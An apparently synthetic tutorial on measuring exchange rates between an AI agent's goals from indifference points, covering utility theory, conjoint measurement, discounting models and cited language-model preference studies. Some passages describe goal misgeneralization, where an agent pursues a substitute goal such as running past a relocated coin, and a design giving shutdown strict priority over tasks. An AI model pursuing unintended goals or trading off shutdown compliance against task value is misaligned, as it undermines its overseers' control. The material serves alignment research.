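# Converting Indifference Points into Exchange Rates between an AI System's Goals

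## Indifference points, exchange rates and competing goals

An indifference point is the setting at which a decision-maker is equally likely to choose either of two options. Economists use indifference points to work out how much of one good a person will give up for another, and animal researchers run similar tests to see how an animal balances competing needs. The same method applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose behaviour serves more than one goal. An experimenter makes one goal steadily harder or more rewarding to pursue until the system's choice reverses, then converts the setting at which it reversed into an exchange rate, which is how much of one goal the system gives up for a given amount of the other. A "goal" here is a description that predicts choices. For example, an agent has the goal of reaching coins if assuming so lets an observer predict where it goes. The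 method does not test whether the agent consciously wants coins.

### A coin and a gem

An agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) starts in a simple maze, 4 steps from a coin and 6 steps from a gem. The run ends when the agent reaches either one. If it walks to the gem, an observer learns that it favours a gem at 6 steps over a coin at 4, but little else. The observer still doesn't know how many extra steps the agent would walk to get the gem instead of the coin, which could be two or a thousand.

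The experimenter keeps the coin 4 steps away, moves the gem farther away one step at a time, and runs the maze many times at each distance. This is called a sweep, a series of tests in which one quantity changes in steps while everything else stays fixed. Suppose the agent takes the gem in 95 runs out of 100 when it is 7 steps away, in 73 at 9 steps, in 50 at 10 and in 12 at 12. The indifference point is 10 steps. The agent values a gem at 10 steps the same as a coin at 4, so six extra steps exactly offset its preference for the gem. Real sweeps rarely produce a split of exactly 50%, so experimenters usually estimate the indifference point with the switch point, where the majority choice changes.

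A 50% split gives an exchange rate only if the agent's preference also reverses as the distance changes. An agent that picks between the two objects at random also splits its choices evenly, but it does so at every distance, so its choices don't give an exchange rate.

The experimenter can also vary the amounts, keeping everything 5 steps away and offering one gem against a growing pile of coins. If the agent chooses the gem over two coins, chooses four coins over the gem, and chooses each equally often when offered three coins, then three coins are the compensating quantity for one gem. A compensating quantity is the whole amount of one good that the agent treats as equal to a stated amount of the other.

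### Preference, utility and the indifference curve

Economists call this way of inferring preferences from behaviour "revealed preference". In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Most economists did not go that far, and still think of a preference as something in the mind for which choices are evidence. The behavioural definition is appealing for AI systems because it can be applied without first settling what goes on inside them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for that reason, and counts any disposition to choose one thing over another as a preference.

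Utility summarizes such choices by giving each option a number, so that the preferred option always has the higher number. This works only if the agent can compare any two options and, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, also prefers A to C.

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, point out that successive positions on a person's scale of preference could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or equally well 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Both series rank the options identically, so choices among those options can't be evidence for one series over the other. Yet the third position has three times the utility of the first in one series and nine times in the other. Choices between gambles narrow the possibilities, but the unit and the zero remain a matter of convention, as they do on a temperature scale. A utility-level ratio, one option's utility divided by another's, therefore has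 no meaning until someone fixes a zero point.

Hicks and Allen built on a quantity that this problem does not affect. On a chart with gems on one axis and coins on the other, an indifference curve joins all the combinations between which the agent is indifferent. Its slope at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, the number of coins that would just make up for the loss of a very small amount of gem, per unit of gem. If a little more gem raises utility at a rate of 6 per gem at some point, and a little more coin raises it at a rate of 2 per coin, the marginal rate of substitution there is 6/2, or three coins per gem. Squaring every utility number changes the two rates to 2U × 6 and 2U × 2, where U is the original utility at that point, but their ratio is still three. Any other relabelling that keeps the order and is smooth enough to have slopes also multiplies both rates by the same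 factor, so the ratio does not change.

The slope can change along the curve, and Hicks and Allen treated this as the normal case. An agent with plenty of gems might give up one for two coins, a second for three more, and a third for five more. The compensating quantity for all three gems is then ten coins, but the opening rate of two coins per gem would give six. A report of an exchange rate should therefore state the kind of rate and its starting point along with the number.

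### A ranking and a rate

An exchange rate, such as one gem for three coins, lets us predict choices that we can't predict from a ranking, such as gems over coins. If the rate holds steady at larger amounts, two gems are worth six coins to the agent, so it would choose two gems over five coins but seven coins over two gems. The ranking is compatible with either choice in both cases. Two agents with the same ranking can still behave very differently. For example, one might choose two coins over a gem, while the other would choose a gem over forty coins.

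The simplest model behind such a prediction multiplies the amount of each goal attained by a goal weight and adds the results: value = (gem weight × gems) + (coin weight × coins). The exchange rate is the gem weight divided by the coin weight. Doubling both weights changes no choice, so only their ratio matters. The model also assumes straight indifference curves, a substantive restriction that an experimenter can test with offers such as the two gems and five coins.

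Medical decisions show why an exchange rate is more useful than a ranking of goals. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had language models diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, and inferred from the decisions how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. If deferring is not an option, a model that weighs a missed illness five times as heavily as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever its probability exceeds one in six. At twenty times, the threshold falls to one in 21. For a patient with a 10% risk, the first model should therefore rule illness out and the second should diagnose it, even though both rank a missed illness as the worse error.

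### Why a trained system may have competing goals

Developers don't write goal weights into most modern AI systems. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and often several goals would have produced the same behaviour. If the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level, the goals "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same path and earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that an observer cannot tell two goals apart by behaviour during training, but can outside it.

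The result may be goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the case where an agent in unfamiliar surroundings keeps its skills but earns little of the intended reward, because it acts as if it were optimizing a different one. One of the paper's game-playing agents ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. An agent that moves around a new maze incompetently has a capability failure instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The coin example is not misspecification, because the reward was correct throughout.

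Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when that goal tracks the reward in training and is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or yields reward more often. Training may do little to correct this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the substitute goal is also a best way of pursuing the true one. Training on such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the substitute goal as well as possible. They also prove that adding a few levels that do distinguish the goals may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues only the substitute goal, as well as possible, then loses at most 0.01 of average return, so a training process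 that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent.

Goals can also accumulate. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then another. They found that the agents' attraction to features of the first object remained after the second round of training.

One goal doesn't have to override the other in every case. An agent might go three steps out of its way for the coin but refuse to go ten. If the coin and exit are always in the same place during training, the training rewards both goals but doesn't determine how far the agent will go out of its way for the coin. To find out, an experimenter has to separate the coin from the exit and measure how the agent's behaviour divides between them.

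### Stated choices, choices with consequences, and behaviour

Unlike a maze agent, which can only act, a language model can also answer questions about what it would choose. This gives experimenters three different kinds of evidence.

A stated choice is an answer with no consequences. Researchers have sometimes disagreed about which choices count as stated. Gu, Wang and Han, in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), compared the principles that models endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and called the decisions revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios, which included runaway trolleys, were still hypothetical and had no consequences for the models. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. Such a choice is consequential, though the model still makes it by answering a question.

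Experimenters can also observe how a model behaves in an environment instead of asking it a question. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three of Anthropic's Claude models move among four rooms containing letters. Partway through one condition, entry began to cost coins, out of a budget of 200. The room on the model's favourite topics cost 20, the rooms of coding problems and repetitive tasks cost 10 each, and the room of criticism cost 2. Where the models went agreed to a notable degree with what they had earlier said they liked, more so in some models and conditions than in others.

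Such agreement cannot be assumed. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a ranking of outcomes to the stated choices of each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fit. They then set the models writing tasks and promised that, if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from high or low in the model's own ranking. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. Attaching a harmful outcome to success made the work worse, so the text about consequences could change the output. This counts against the explanation that the models simply did not respond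 to a fictional sponsor. On this evidence, an exchange rate computed from hypothetical choices needs a separate test before anyone uses it to forecast what a system does at work.

### What the conversion assumes

Converting a reversal into an exchange rate requires a common scale for the two goals, a model of cost and delay, and a model of noise. It also requires that no unlisted goal change along with the sweep.

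If two goals share a common scale, enough of one can make up for a loss of the other. Some agents may have no such scale. If an agent puts gems first and considers coins only to break ties, no number of coins will reverse its choice, and a sweep that ends without a reversal gives at most a lower bound on the exchange rate. Other agents may have no settled comparison to report. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Those answers made up between 48% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned them all into apparent preferences.

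Moving the gem from 6 steps away to 10 increased both the effort of reaching it and the delay before getting it. If each step reduces a reward's value by a fixed amount, the reversal shows that the gem is worth more than the coin by six times that amount. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a constant factor, the same reversal gives a ratio between their values. Limited foresight can distort either figure. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, note that an agent in a cooperative game may look selfish only because it plans one move ahead, and they estimate discounting, short planning, habit and random lapses alongside preferences.

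The agent took the gem in only 73 runs out of 100 because its choices are noisy. Researchers usually model this noise with a random utility model, which gives each option a fixed value plus a random part. A 73% choice rate may reflect a small difference in value with little noise, or a large difference with a lot of noise. At the indifference point the fixed values are equal, so the size of the noise doesn't matter, provided the agent has no position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their models and had to remove them statistically.

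The remaining assumption is the hardest to check, because the list of possible goals is open-ended. An agent that runs right may be heading for the right-hand side or for the tall wall there, as Langosco and colleagues noted of their own coin-trained agent before running further tests. Moving a gem may also move it closer to something else that attracts the agent. With language models, the amount of work often creates this ambiguity. A model that converts 10 temperatures to Celsius when it could have converted 20 may be avoiding tedium, or it may just favour short answers. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues also let models choose between a short version and one twice as long for creative tasks such as writing metaphors, then compared tedious and creative tasks at equal output length. Many of the models chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, which a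 general preference for short answers would not explain.

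## From a switch point to a ratio of weights

Turning an indifference point into a ratio of goal weights takes one line of algebra. Let x_A be the amount of goal A on offer, such as a number of gems, and let f_A be a function that turns this amount into a degree of attainment. In the simplest model, an option that serves only goal A has the value w_A f_A(x_A), where w_A is the goal weight, and an option that serves only goal B has the value w_B f_B(x_B). At the indifference point the two values are equal:

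w_A f_A(x_A) = w_B f_B(x_B), so w_A/w_B = f_B(x_B)/f_A(x_A).

A sweep gives the experimenter the two amounts at the switch point, say one gem and three coins, but the ratio of weights also depends on the two attainment functions, which the sweep doesn't measure. If attainment rises in proportion to amount for both goals, the gem weight is three times the coin weight. If coins have diminishing returns, so that f_B(x) = √x, the same switch point gives a ratio of √3, or about 1.7.

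The ratio of weights also depends on the units used to measure attainment. Suppose a level contains two gems and ten coins, and the experimenter measures attainment as the fraction collected. One gem is then 0.5 of the gem goal and three coins are 0.3 of the coin goal, so the gem weight is 0.6 times the coin weight. The coin goal now has the larger weight, although the agent still trades one gem for three coins. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences over options with several attributes, warn against asking which attribute is "more important" and using the answer as a weight. The question has no definite meaning unless it specifies an amount of each attribute.

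The weight also depends on the units when the choices involve money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had language models choose between investment portfolios. They scored each portfolio as its expected return minus β times the average of its squared return, so β is the weight on risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 20%. A model indifferent between them has a β of about 1.67 if returns are written as decimals, and 0.0167 if they are written as percentages.

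### When a ratio of amounts is enough

The weight ratio equals a simple ratio of amounts only if the value of each goal is linear in its amount and the options differ in nothing else. Linearity often fails. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If every pair of trousers had one fixed value and every jacket another, the first preference would imply that a pair of trousers is worth more than a jacket, so six pairs would be worth more than three of each. Diminishing returns explain both preferences.

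Other differences between the options can shift the indifference point. Suppose the gem lies in a corridor that the agent favours for some unrelated reason, and that this attraction is worth one coin. An agent that is indifferent between the gem and three coins then values the gem itself at only two. A second indifference point can correct for this only if the agent values each gem equally. If the agent also treats two gems in that corridor as equal to five coins, subtracting the first point from the second removes the corridor's contribution and leaves two coins for the second gem. But an agent that doesn't care about corridors, and values a first gem at three coins and a second at two, has the same two indifference points. The experimenter has to move the gems out of the corridor to tell these agents apart. In mazes, the most common extra difference is distance, which needs its own model.

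### Measuring the attainment scale

Experimenters can build f from indifference points instead of guessing its shape, using a fixed step in one good to measure steps in the other. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this with a consultant choosing an office. At an office with 70% of clients nearby, the consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting in return for another 8 percentage points of clients. At 78%, the consultant would need another 10 points to accept the same five minutes. The steps from 70% to 78% and from 78% to 88% have equal value because each offsets the same five minutes.

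The procedure also works for an agent that collects everything in whichever room it enters. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a room with one gem and a room with three coins. Suppose it is also indifferent between a room with eight coins and a room with one gem and three coins. The first three coins are then together worth one gem, and so are the next five. Measured in gems, the value of the coins is 0 at no coins, 1 at three coins and 2 at eight. Measurement theorists call such a series of steps of equal value a standard sequence.

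A mistake about the first three coins shifts every later mark. Standard sequences also require many judgements about made-up options, and Bouyssou and Pirlot note that decision analysts seldom use the full procedure with people. This method may suit AI systems better, since an agent can repeat the same choice thousands of times without tiring or remembering its last answer.

The experimenter chooses the unit (the value of one gem) and where each scale starts. According to a theorem that Bouyssou and Pirlot set out, these are the only free choices if the values of the two goods add and the amounts can vary finely enough. Multiplying both scales by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each gives new scales that fit the same choices. These changes preserve the ratio between two differences in value, but not the ratio between two levels.

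### One pair of utilities, three exchange rates

Suppose an agent's utility for N units of good 1 is U1 = ln N, and its utility for N units of good 2 is U2 = 1.2 ln N + 0.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. For each good, every doubling of N adds a fixed amount of utility, so each additional unit adds less than the last. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted curves of this form to the choices of the language model GPT-4o.

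At 10 units of each good, utility rises at a rate of 1/10 per unit of good 1 and 1.2/10 per unit of good 2. If the agent holds both goods together and their utilities add, the marginal rate of substitution is 0.12/0.1, or 1.2 units of good 1 per unit of good 2. The constant 0.5 doesn't change this rate because it doesn't affect the slope. The rate does depend on the starting amounts, and with 10 units of good 1 and 20 of good 2, it is 0.6.

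The compensating quantity, by contrast, is the number of units of good 1 that the agent treats as equal to all 10 units of good 2. Ten units of good 2 have a utility of 1.2 × 2.303 + 0.5 = 3.263. Matching this requires ln N = 3.263, so N is about 26.1 units of good 1, or 2.6 per unit of good 2. That is more than twice the marginal rate for the same agent.

The utility-level ratio, 3.263/2.303 = 1.42, isn't a rate at which the agent would swap anything. Adding 10 to both utilities doesn't change any choice between the goods, but it lowers the ratio to 13.263/12.303 = 1.08. A large enough constant would bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

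| Units of each good | Marginal rate (good 1 per good 2) | Good 1 needed to match good 2 | Compensating rate per unit | Level ratio U2/U1 | Level ratio after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.65 | 1.65 | undefined (0.5/0) | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 26.1 | 2.6 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 414 | 4.1 | 1.31 | 1.10 |

The compensating rate grows with the amount, from 1.65 per unit at one unit to 4.1 at a hundred. If we set the two utilities equal, the amount of good 1 that matches N units of good 2 is e^0.5 × N^1.2, and dividing by N gives a rate of 1.65 × N^0.2. For any two curves a₁ ln N + b₁ and a₂ ln N + b₂, the compensating rate is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a₁) × N^(a₂/a₁ − 1). The exponent on N is zero only when the log slopes a₁ and a₂ are equal, so only then can a researcher quote one rate for every amount.

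The rate also depends on which good the experimenter holds fixed. The earlier rate of 2.6 units of good 1 per unit of good 2 came from fixing good 2 at 10 units. If good 1 is fixed at 10 units instead, the matching amount of good 2 is about 4.5 units, which gives a rate of about 2.2.

### Zero points and what choices can establish

The effect of adding a constant to a good's scale depends on the options. If every option contains an amount of each good, an analyst can add 10 to one scale and 3 to the other without changing the predicted choices, because every option's total rises by 13. If each option contains only one of the goods, the constants must be equal. Removing the 0.5 from U2 alone would change the predicted choices and cut the compensating quantity at 10 units from 26.1 to 15.8.

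Access to a model's internals doesn't provide a natural zero either. For open models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits, the scores from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next word or symbol. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they used the gap between the logits of the two answers and estimated how fast it changed with return and with risk. The trade-off between return and risk is minus the ratio of these two slopes, so the unit of the logits cancels too.

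The marginal rate of 1.2 requires more evidence than the compensating quantity of 26.1. A second agent could have utilities N for good 1 and 1.65 × N^1.2 for good 2. These are the exponentials of the first agent's utilities, so both agents make the same choices between an amount of one good and an amount of the other. But if the second agent's utilities add when it holds both goods, its marginal rate at 10 units of each is 3.1. Sweeps that offer one good against the other can't distinguish these agents. To do that, the experimenter needs choices between mixtures of the goods, or an assumption about noise that links differences in utility to how often the agent chooses each option.

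### Checking rates around a cycle

If all of an agent's goals share a single scale, exchange rates measured separately should agree. If one sweep finds that a gem is worth three coins and another finds that a coin is worth two keys, then a gem should be worth six keys. In general, if rate(A,B) is the number of units of B that match one unit of A, and rates don't vary with amount, then rate(A,B) × rate(B,C) should equal rate(A,C).

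Suppose a direct sweep puts the gem's value at ten keys. The agent then chooses a gem over nine keys, nine keys over four coins (worth eight keys), and four coins over a gem. It would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the gem it started with. No assignment of utilities can reproduce these choices, and a goal weight calculated from one of the sweeps would mispredict the others.

A consistent ranking is weaker evidence than this. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found that the probability of circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest language models. Buchanan and Foster also found that rankings of portfolios were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But the gem, coin and key produce a circle only at amounts between the predicted rate and the measured one. Compared one against one, they form an ordinary ranking with the gem first and the key last.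 Buchanan and Foster also found that the strength of a model's preference between two portfolios shifted when they added a third that was worse than both. Such a shift can move an indifference point without changing the ranking.

The multiplication rule can wrongly flag a consistent agent as inconsistent when rates depend on amount. If we add a third good with utility 0.8 ln N to the logarithmic example, then at 10 units, good 2 is worth 2.6 units of good 1 per unit, and good 1 is worth 1.8 units of good 3 per unit. Multiplying these rates gives about 4.6, but the direct rate from good 2 to good 3 is 5.9. They differ because the second rate was measured at 10 units of good 1, while the first comparison ended at 26.1. Chaining whole quantities avoids this error. Ten units of good 2 match 26.1 units of good 1, which match 59 units of good 3, and comparing good 2 directly with good 3 also gives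 59.

Coarse sweeps create the opposite problem, because a wide range of results passes. If the agent switches from the gem somewhere between three and four coins, and from a coin somewhere between two and three keys, the gem could be worth anything from six to twelve keys. A directly measured rate of ten keys would therefore be consistent. Bouyssou and Pirlot make a related point about measuring length. If an observer judges slightly different rods equally long, a chain of such judgements can connect rods that plainly differ.

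The check also has to use rates from separate sweeps. If a researcher fits one set of utilities to all the choices and calculates every compensating quantity from the fitted curves, the quantities will chain together perfectly whatever the choices were, because the fit imposes a single scale.

### Testing whether values add

The cycle check tests for a common scale, but it doesn't test whether the values of two goals add up when an option serves both. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a theory of when choices among combinations of attributes can be represented by scoring each attribute separately and adding the scores. Gérard Debreu had reached similar results in economics a few years earlier. The theory's conditions apply to the choices themselves, so an experimenter can test additivity without knowing the scores in advance.

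Independence is the most basic of these conditions. If the agent prefers two gems to one when each option comes with five coins, it should still prefer two when each comes with fifty. More generally, whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the counterexample of a meal, where someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish has no single score for red wine.

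With only two goods, independence isn't enough. The additional requirement is called the Thomsen condition, and it applies to options that combine both goods. Suppose an agent is indifferent

- between 1 gem with 2 coins and 0 gems with 5 coins, and
- between 2 gems with 2 coins and 0 gems with 9 coins.

In the first line, one gem is worth as much as the step from 2 coins to 5. In the second, two gems are worth as much as the step from 2 coins to 9. If values add, subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the second gem is worth as much as the step from 5 coins to 9, so the agent must be indifferent between 2 gems with 5 coins and 1 gem with 9 coins. If it is instead indifferent between 2 gems with 5 coins and 1 gem with 7, no separate scores for gems and coins can account for its choices, and a fixed gem weight would misdescribe them.

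An agent that passes the test might still combine its goals by multiplying. If its value is gems^0.6 × coins^0.4, taking logarithms gives 0.6 ln(gems) + 0.4 ln(coins), a sum that ranks outcomes in the same order. Both formulas predict the same choices between guaranteed outcomes, so passing the test doesn't show that the agent adds rather than multiplies. The exchange rate between gems and coins is the same under both formulas.

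When there are three or more goods and all of them affect choice, the Thomsen condition no longer has to be assumed. Independence must then hold for every group of goods, which is a much stronger requirement than independence with two goods. These results also assume that amounts can vary finely enough to produce exact matches.

Most experiments offer few options, so exact matches are rare. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a strict ranking of nine options, built from three levels on each of two attributes. The ranking satisfies independence, and the Thomsen condition doesn't apply because there are no ties. Yet no additive scores fit the ranking, because two of its comparisons together imply that one option has a higher total than another, and two other comparisons imply the reverse. To catch such cases, a researcher can write each observed choice as an inequality between sums of scores and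 use linear programming to search for scores that satisfy them all. If there are none, the researcher can look for scores that break as few of the inequalities as possible, which is usually necessary with noisy choices anyway.

Even where scores exist, a ranking may be consistent with a wide range of them. In another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, the bottom level of an attribute scores 0 and the top level scores 3, and a complete ranking of six options fits equally well whether the middle level scores 1 or 2. The step from bottom to middle could therefore be half or twice the size of the step from middle to top. Indifference points narrow this range much faster than ordinary choices do, because each adds an equation rather than an inequality.

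### Strict priority and goals that level off

An agent that uses coins only to break ties between equal amounts of gem has no finite exchange rate between the two. Decision theorists call this strict priority lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It violates the Archimedean condition, under which a small gain in value, repeated enough times, exceeds any larger gain.

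A sweep that reaches 1,000 coins without a reversal gives only a lower bound on the exchange rate, since an agent with a rate of 5,000 coins per gem would produce the same result. If the amount of gem can vary, offering a smaller fraction of a gem can raise the bound. If the agent still chooses a hundredth of a gem over 1,000 coins, a linear exchange rate would have to exceed 100,000 coins per gem, though no finite set of tests can establish that the rate is infinite.

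If extra coins add less and less value, an agent can seem to give gems strict priority over coins even when it doesn't. Let the value of x coins be x/(x + 5), which approaches 1 without reaching it, and let the value of a gem be 1.5. No number of coins matches a whole gem, but half a gem has a value of 0.75, which 15 coins match exactly. The agent trades gems for coins at small amounts and has a marginal rate of substitution there, so offering smaller amounts of gem distinguishes it from an agent with strict priority. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a business example in which no profit makes a firm indifferent between investing in cocaine and investing in software. They point out that measuring an additive scale doesn't require compensation for every such gap, only that wherever one amount of a good is too little and another is too much, an exact match lies between them.

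A designer may want no finite rate to exist. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI system that should shut down when told to and otherwise be useful. If obeying the instruction has a finite weight, a sufficiently valuable task outweighs it, so they propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task. In such a system, a reversal at any task value would be evidence that the design had failed. If a sweep of task values found no reversal, that would only raise the lower bound on the rate.

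Language models may also apply a priority rule because their instructions leave a gap. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models an imaginary person's ranking of single items, then asked about bundles that the ranking couldn't settle. The models almost always favoured the bundle containing the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20, and they seldom mentioned this assumption. The prompt supplied the preferences, so the result doesn't reveal the models' own goals. But it is a reason for caution with prompts that tell a model to put one goal ahead of another without giving amounts, because a sweep that never reverses may then reflect how the model read the instruction.

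### Hard thresholds

A hard threshold can produce a clean switch point even when there is no exchange rate. Suppose an agent needs three coins to open an exit and otherwise wants only gems. If it has to choose between one gem and a growing pile of coins, it takes the gem when the pile has one or two coins and the pile when it has three or more. An experimenter who stops there would probably report about three coins per gem.

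Repeating the sweep with more gems exposes the error. The agent still switches at three coins when the alternative is two gems or five, so the apparent rate falls from 3 coins per gem to 1.5 and then to 0.6. If the agent were trading one goal against the other, the switch point should move as the number of gems grows. A sharp switch is not reliable evidence that an agent isn't making this trade, because an agent that does make it switches just as abruptly when its choices have very little noise.

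A simple test of continuity does not settle it either. Buchanan and Foster gradually improved one portfolio from worse than a reference portfolio to better than it, and counted a model as continuous if its probability of choosing that portfolio rose from below 50% to above 50% at some point. Their models nearly always passed. An agent with a hard threshold would also pass, because its probability would jump from below 50% to above 50% without ever being 50%.

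### Incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor treats them as equal. Forcing the agent to choose hides this. Benavoli and colleagues discuss people whose preferences an AI system is trying to learn. They show that someone who must choose between incomparable options may pick at random and so reverse earlier choices, which makes them look irrational to the system.

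Indifference and incomparability can both produce an even split, but a small improvement to one option can help distinguish them. If an agent is indifferent between a gem and three coins, adding a fourth coin should make it favor the coins. If it can't compare them, the split may stay near even at four coins and at five. In a sweep, incomparability therefore appears as a plateau. The agent might reliably choose the gem over one coin and seven coins over the gem, with no clear trend from two coins to six. A report should then give a range of two to six coins per gem, because any single switch point inside the plateau would be an accident of sampling. Heavy noise also spreads the change over many settings, but the rate of choosing the coins should then keep rising across them. Seeing this difference can take many runs.

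Position bias complicates the reading further. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models forced to answer "A" or "B" sometimes gave the same letter regardless of the options' order. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split, which improved how well fitted utilities predicted other choices. The researchers interpret the habit as a way of expressing indifference. The better fit supports treating these pairs as even, but it isn't evidence that the two options have equal value, because a model with no settled view of how they compare could answer the same way.

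Letting the model answer "equal" or "depends" can help. Mahajan and colleagues excluded both replies when they ranked models' preferences from their choices in moral dilemmas, but in a sweep it would be worth counting each separately. A cluster of "equal" replies at one setting would suggest an indifference point, while "depends" replies across a wide band would suggest that the model has no single exchange rate.

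## How distance and delay change the ratio

To convert a switch point in distance into a ratio of goal weights, an experimenter needs a rule for how much value each extra step removes. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take object A, which is 12 steps away, and object B, which is 4 steps away. Depending on the rule, A could be worth 1% more than B or more than twice as much.

### One switch point, three models

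Under exponential discounting, each step multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. An object with weight w at a distance of d steps is then worth w × γ^d to an agent that has yet to set out. At the indifference point the two discounted values are equal:

w_A γ^12 = w_B γ^4, so w_A/w_B = γ^(-8).

The ratio is 1.008 if γ is 0.999, 1.08 if γ is 0.99 and 2.32 if γ is 0.9.

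Under hyperbolic discounting, an object's value is its weight divided by 1 + kd, where d is its distance and k sets how quickly value falls with distance. The first few steps remove a larger share of the value than later ones. With k = 0.1, indifference between A at 12 steps and B at 4 steps means that w_A/2.2 = w_B/1.4, so the ratio w_A/w_B is 1.57. The ratio rises with k but never exceeds 3, the ratio of the two distances.

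A step cost, c, is a fixed loss for each step, whatever the goal. Killeen (2015), in *The Arithmetic of Discounting*, proposes that people treat waiting in a similar way, subtracting the unpleasantness of a delay from the value of the reward instead of shrinking the reward by a percentage. For the maze agent, indifference gives

w_A - 12c = w_B - 4c, so w_A - w_B = 8c.

A is worth 8c more than B, but the ratio of their weights depends on how large the weights are compared with c. If B is worth 100c, A is worth 108c, or 1.08 times as much. If B is worth 8c, A is worth 16c, or twice as much.

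When the agent can also end the run without fetching A or B, the experimenter can measure w_B in units of c by moving B away until the agent stops fetching it. If the agent stops at 20 steps, w_B = 20c and w_A = 28c, for a ratio of 1.4. Many maze agents can't end the run this way. For them, the experimenter can infer only that B is worth at least the 4c needed to reach it, assuming the agent would rather fetch B than stand still. This again caps the ratio at 3.

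Taking logarithms of the exponential equation gives ln w_A - ln w_B = 8 × ln(1/γ). Each step subtracts the same amount, ln(1/γ), from the logarithm of the value, so exponential discounting looks just like a step cost on a logarithmic scale. This makes the two models hard to tell apart.

### Moving both objects farther away

Repeating the sweep with B at several distances separates hyperbolic discounting from the other two models. Exponential discounting and a step cost both predict a constant gap. If eight extra steps offset A's advantage when B is 4 steps away, eight extra steps also offset it when B is 40 steps away. Under hyperbolic discounting the gap grows. If r is the ratio w_A/w_B, and d_A and d_B are the distances at indifference, setting the two discounted values equal gives

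d_A = r d_B + (r - 1)/k.

This is a straight line whose slope is the weight ratio r. The experimenter can measure r without knowing k, then work out k from where the line meets the vertical axis.

| Distance of B | Distance of A at indifference, exponential or step cost | Distance of A at indifference, hyperbolic with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 21.4 |
| 20 | 28 | 37.1 |
| 40 | 48 | 68.6 |

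The distances tested for B should be far apart, so that an error in a switch point changes the slope less. If B is placed at 4 and 10 steps, an error of one step in either switch point changes the slope by 1/6, so a true ratio of 1.57 could be measured as 1.40 or 1.74. If B is placed at 4 and 40 steps, the same error changes the slope by less than 0.03.

If the gap is constant, the extra sweeps are evidence against hyperbolic discounting but don't narrow down the ratio. Under exponential discounting the gap is ln r/ln(1/γ), so a large ratio with heavy discounting can give the same gap as a small ratio with light discounting.

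In 1987, the psychologist James Mazur published a version of this test for animals, called the adjusting-delay procedure. A pigeon chose between a small amount of grain after a fixed delay and a larger amount after a delay that the apparatus adjusted during the session until the bird chose each about equally often. Mazur then repeated the procedure with different fixed delays. Plotting the adjusted delay against the fixed delay gave lines with slopes above 1 that met the vertical axis above zero, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

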